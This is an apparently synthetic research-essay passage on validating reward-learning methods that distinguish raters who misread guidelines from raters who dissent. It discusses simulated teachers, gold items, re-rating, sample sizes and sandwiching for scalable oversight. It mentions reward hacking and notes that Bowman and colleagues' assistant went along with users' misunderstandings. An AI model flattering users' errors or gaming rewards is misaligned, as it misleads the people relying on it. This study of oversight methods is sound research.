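To measure false attribution, an experiment needs a control group of people who understand the guidelines but disagree with them. In the example, their labels are identical to the misreaders' labels, so a method that uses only labels and correctly identifies 90% of misreaders will also misclassify about 90% of dissenters as misreaders. Distinguishing the two groups requires other evidence, such as answers to comprehension questions or written explanations.

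Even with explanations, the distinction is hard to draw. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it stood by their explanation. They then tested how well several automatic methods found the errors. GPT-4 did best, but only 46 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were errors. At least 43 of the others were valid labels for items with more than one defensible answer. A developer who reversed all 100 labels would have overruled reasonable people nearly half the time, though today's models would probably do better.

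### Simulated raters

The easiest experiment to run uses simulated raters. Researchers choose the intended rule, program some raters to misread it, and check whether the method recovers the rule. They know exactly which raters are confused, and they can repeat the experiment thousands of times.

The best-known precedent is a benchmark for systems that learn from comparisons between video clips of their behaviour. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated six teachers who compare clips of robots walking or handling objects:

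| Teacher | How it compares clips | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward | None |
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 | Slips |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random | Slips |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are bad | None |
| Equal | Calls clips equally good if their rewards are close | None |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Stable bias |

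Each learning method's score was the true reward its robot earned, divided by the true reward earned by a robot trained directly on that reward. The two methods tested did fairly well with teachers who gave correct labels but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers.

B-Pref is a good model for a test of confusion-aware learning because it scores the robot's behavior rather than how well the learner predicts the teacher. But its "mistake" is a random error, and only its myopic teacher is consistently wrong. Lindner and El-Assady also object that none of its simulated errors is based on research on cognitive biases or data on people. Later work has mostly used random errors or none. *RIME* (2024) presents a method for noisy preferences but still simulates mistakes as random flips, and the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*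 (2026) use only perfect labels.

One exception is *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which simulates three annotators: one consistently rates a trap too highly, one rates it accurately, and one rates it erratically. The system becomes cautious wherever the three disagree, which protects against one annotator's stable error but not against an error that all three share.

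A useful simulation would compare misreadings with slips that produce the same number of wrong labels. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues compared random errors with errors that the student model could reproduce perfectly, and found that the kind of error greatly affected what the student learned. The simulation should also include dissenters whose labels match the misreaders', and some misreadings missing from the method's list, such as taking "shorter" to mean "fewer sentences". If the same researchers plant the misreading "prefer the fuller" and also put it on the method's list, success shows little more than that the code works. It would be better for one team to choose the misreadings and another to build the method.

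Simulations can't show how often people misread guidelines or how they misread them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided artificial errors for a related reason, citing earlier research that found such errors easy to spot.

### Real raters with altered guidelines

Researchers can make the errors more realistic by recruiting people and randomly giving some of them altered guidelines. Half might read "prefer the shorter" and half "prefer the fuller". The researchers know what each person was told, but the slips, fatigue and judgements about correctness are real. Random assignment should also make the two groups similar in other respects.

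Researchers have already shown that they can change labels this way. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned people to three sets of hate speech instructions, and Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences about driving by showing them different videos first. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues asked some people whether a picture or comment broke a rule, such as a ban on large or aggressive-looking dogs in a block of flats, and asked others only whether it had the features that the rule prohibited. On average, people who answered the factual question reported the features more often than the other group reported violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and school meals, although both questions should in principle have identified the same violations.

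Balagopalan and colleagues don't think either group was obviously making a mistake. People may want to be surer before accusing someone of breaking a rule than before describing a dog as large. A confusion-aware method would be wrong to infer that one group had misread the other's instructions, so data like these would make a good test.

The main weakness of this design is that a rater who receives "prefer the fuller" and picks the fuller answer hasn't misread anything. If asked to recite the guidelines, they will quote their copy correctly. A rater who really misreads the guidelines has the right text in front of them and may notice at any time that it contradicts their interpretation.

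A more realistic experiment would give everyone a true but badly worded rule, of the kind that pilot raters often misunderstand, and randomly give some people a clearer version. The researchers would then have to find out who had misread the rule, but the misreadings would be the raters' own. They should keep people who fail a comprehension quiz, whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded, because those are the people the method is supposed to help.

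### Gold items

To find out whether a natural misreading has shifted a label in the wrong direction, researchers need gold items. Several guideline authors should label the same pairs separately, before seeing the raters' choices. When they agree, their verdict is the best available evidence of the intended instruction. Pairs they disagree on belong in a separate set, used to check that the learner stays uncertain. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly recommends checking whether the text and the coding rule yield a stable answer before using a human label to judge a model.

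Many of the gold pairs should have two correct answers of different lengths, to expose a reversed length rule. Some of them should be used to calibrate the method and others only for the final test.

A test built from pairs that current models get wrong may collect bad gold labels as well as difficult pairs, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the gold label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built this way. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from the older ImageNet collection had no correct label among the accepted answers, compared with 11% in ImageNet itself. Another benchmark, ImageNet-A, showed no such increase, so the problem is avoidable. A confusion-aware method tested on bad gold labels could lose points for correct answers or gain them for repeating an author's mistake.

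Gold items can show that a rater's labels differ from what the guideline writers intended, but not why, because a rater who disagrees with the guidelines fails the same items as one who misreads them. If most raters fail, the guidelines may be at fault. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that when more than a fifth of a dataset's labels are wrong, defective guidelines are a more likely cause than careless annotators.

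### Re-rating after clarification

Asking raters to judge the same pairs again can help separate these causes. In VariErr, annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. A rejected explanation suggests a slip or a change of mind, but an upheld one doesn't rule out a consistent misreading.

The researchers should therefore clarify the rule for a random half of the raters before the second round and give the other half an irrelevant note of similar length. At the 20% slip rate, a misreader who accepts the clarification will change 68% of their choices. A misreader who reads the irrelevant note will change 32%, all because of slips. A rater who understood the rule from the start will change about 32% after either note.

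Some dissenters will start to follow the rule once they see how much the developer cares about it, and will look like misreaders. To reduce this problem, the researchers can ask raters after the first round of labelling which answer the guidelines favour and, separately, which answer they think should win. A dissenter should say that the guidelines favour the shorter answer but that the longer one should win. A misreader will get the question about the guidelines wrong at first and right after the clarification. These questions can also identify members for the control group, although raters who fear for their jobs may hide their objections.

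Raters may also remain confused after a clarification. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in images, using brief instructions, longer ones, or longer ones with pictures. The extra text made no significant difference. When pictures were added, the number of outlines that completely missed the instrument fell by a median of 34% across five groups of annotators. Raters who don't change their labels after reading a longer explanation may therefore be dissenters, or they may still be confused. Researchers validating the method should include worked examples in the clarification and then ask the comprehension question again.

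### The system finally trained

A method could correct many labels and still barely change the system's behaviour. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) traced the effects of faulty tests in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A task that the system never solved gave it almost no training signal, so a faulty test there did little harm. The damage came from faulty tests that the system sometimes passed. In one such task, 30 of 40 attempts did what was asked and earned nothing, while the only rewarded attempt did more than was asked. Filtering out tasks with a zero pass rate removed only the harmless errors.

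The last test should therefore compare trained systems. One learns from the raters' labels as given, another from the reinterpreted labels, and a third from the intended labels, to show how well a system can do when the labels are right. The guideline authors then judge the systems' answers to new prompts without knowing which system produced them. Each version needs several training runs, because chance can change which one looks better.

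Balagopalan and colleagues tested most of the steps from altered instructions to final behaviour. They trained models on both sets of labels and tested how well the models predicted whether people would say a rule had been broken. Models trained on the factual labels reported too many violations and were less accurate, by about as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been randomly corrupted. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) changed only the training labels for three older systems that identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. When the systems were tested on data that had not been relabelled, accuracy rose by several percentage points. Both studies isolate the effect of the labels, as a test of confusion-aware learning needs to.

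#### Sandwiching

Researchers in AI safety use a related design called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The system's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the system without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions, alone or after chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

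| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best version | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Measured by the recovery formula, the assistant closed the gap between people alone and the experts by 55% on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. The study had only four participants for each set, after the researchers excluded one unusually good performer from each. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of combining people and AI depend heavily on the task.

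A validation study could keep the experts out until the end, as in Bowman and colleagues' design. Non-expert raters would label the data, the method would interpret their labels, and the people who wrote the guidelines would see only the resulting system. This would show whether the method works when nobody is available to correct it. But Bowman and colleagues define non-experts as people who understand the task and lack only knowledge or skill. That definition excludes misreading, so a new version would have to drop the requirement that raters understand the task. Even so, their participants noticed that the assistant sometimes went along with their misunderstandings because it accepted corrections so readily.

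*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer. It studies non-experts who know roughly what software they want but can't fully specify it, and measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. But the target is still the non-expert's own intention, whereas a rater is supposed to carry out someone else's.

Testing the final system shows whether the method matters in practice, but is poor at showing why. For example, a system might write short answers because it preferred them before training. The system's behaviour also can't reveal false attribution, since a method that silently overruled every dissenter might produce exactly the system the authors wanted.

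### How many raters would it take?

A single experiment could combine most of these designs. The guideline authors label their gold pairs, and raters work from guidelines that contain a confusingly worded length rule. Researchers randomly assign the raters to a standard arm, where labels are taken at face value, or a confusion-aware arm, where raters also answer comprehension questions and the system reinterprets labels that it attributes to misreading. Separate arms are necessary because a question can change how someone labels the next pair. A group of known dissenters also goes through the confusion-aware procedure. The dataset has to record who gave each label and include many pairs for each rule because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, researchers can't look for differences in interpretation without this information.

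If one rater in six has the rule backwards and everyone slips 20% of the time, 70% of labels will match the authors' intention. Perfect correction would raise this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 labels,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A method that closed only half the gap, from 70% to 75%, would need about 1,250.

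This formula assumes that every label is independent, as if 290 people had each judged one pair. Labels from the same person are usually more alike. If each rater gives *k* labels and the correlation between them is ρ, we multiply *n* by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each arm then needs about 1,000 labels, or 20 raters.

That correlation is probably too low for misreading, because misreading is a trait of the rater. In this example, a misreader matches the intended labels 20% of the time and other raters match them 80%. The variance between raters is therefore 1/6 × 5/6 × 0.6² = 0.05. Dividing by the total variance of a label, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, gives a correlation of 0.24.

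| Correlation within a rater | Labels per arm | Raters per arm, at 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 570 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.24 | 3,700 | 74 |
| 0.30 | 4,550 | 91 |

The lowest and highest values are rough estimates from real annotators. Chew and colleagues fitted their model of labelling error to the VariErr data. Their results imply a correlation of about 0.02 if an error means a label that differs from the consensus, and 0.30 if it means one that the annotator later rejected. Both figures are unreliable because they come from only four annotators, and neither measures misreading directly.

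The figure of 74 raters is cautious. Perfect correction would remove the extra correlation from one arm, and about 45 raters per arm would then be enough. Recruiting more raters would help more than collecting more labels from each one. With a correlation of 0.24, going from 50 to 500 labels per rater reduces the number of raters needed only from 74 to about 70.

The sample size for dissenters needs a separate calculation, which should count people rather than labels because the method makes one decision about each person. If the method correctly attributes confusion to none of 20 dissenters, its true false-attribution rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would require about 60 dissenters and no errors.

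### What would count against these methods?

The most damaging result would be a false-attribution rate close to the share of misreaders that the method catches, because that would mean the method is detecting disagreement and labeling it confusion. It would be nearly as bad if the method labeled many raters as confused in a group where everyone had understood the rule.

Researchers could also give the learner an outdated copy of the guidelines, so that the raters are right and the learner is wrong. A good method should become less confident as more raters independently contradict it, and ask someone. If it keeps reversing their labels, it isn't safe to use without supervision.

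Confusion-aware reward learning should also be compared with simple alternatives, such as explaining the rule again, reversing the length preferences of raters who fail a few gold items, or having a language model apply the guidelines. If one of these recovers as much with no more false attribution, a developer has little reason to model raters' beliefs, even if the confusion-aware method passes the other tests.

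Success on planted misreadings would be encouraging but not decisive. A planted misreading is usually simple, constant throughout the job and unrelated to the rater's abilities. Natural ones may be vague, come and go, or apply only to difficult pairs. If all the raters share a misreading, a method that looks for unusual raters will miss it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) gives the same warning about measures of agreement. Natural misreadings can also be hard to distinguish from dissent, because a rater who dislikes a rule may be quicker to believe it says something else.

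Validation results also depend on who the raters are. In the study by Rädsch and colleagues, professional annotators' odds of completely missing an instrument were about a tenth of those of Mechanical Turk workers. The misreadings that remain after professional training are probably rarer and subtler, so a method tuned on crowdworkers could find few of them and wrongly flag these more careful raters.

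The best remedy is to collect natural misreadings during pilots, confirm them through interviews and re-rating, and hide some from the method's developers. If the method recovers the planted misreadings but not the hidden natural ones, it has learned to undo the researchers' changes to the guidelines rather than the raters' mistakes.
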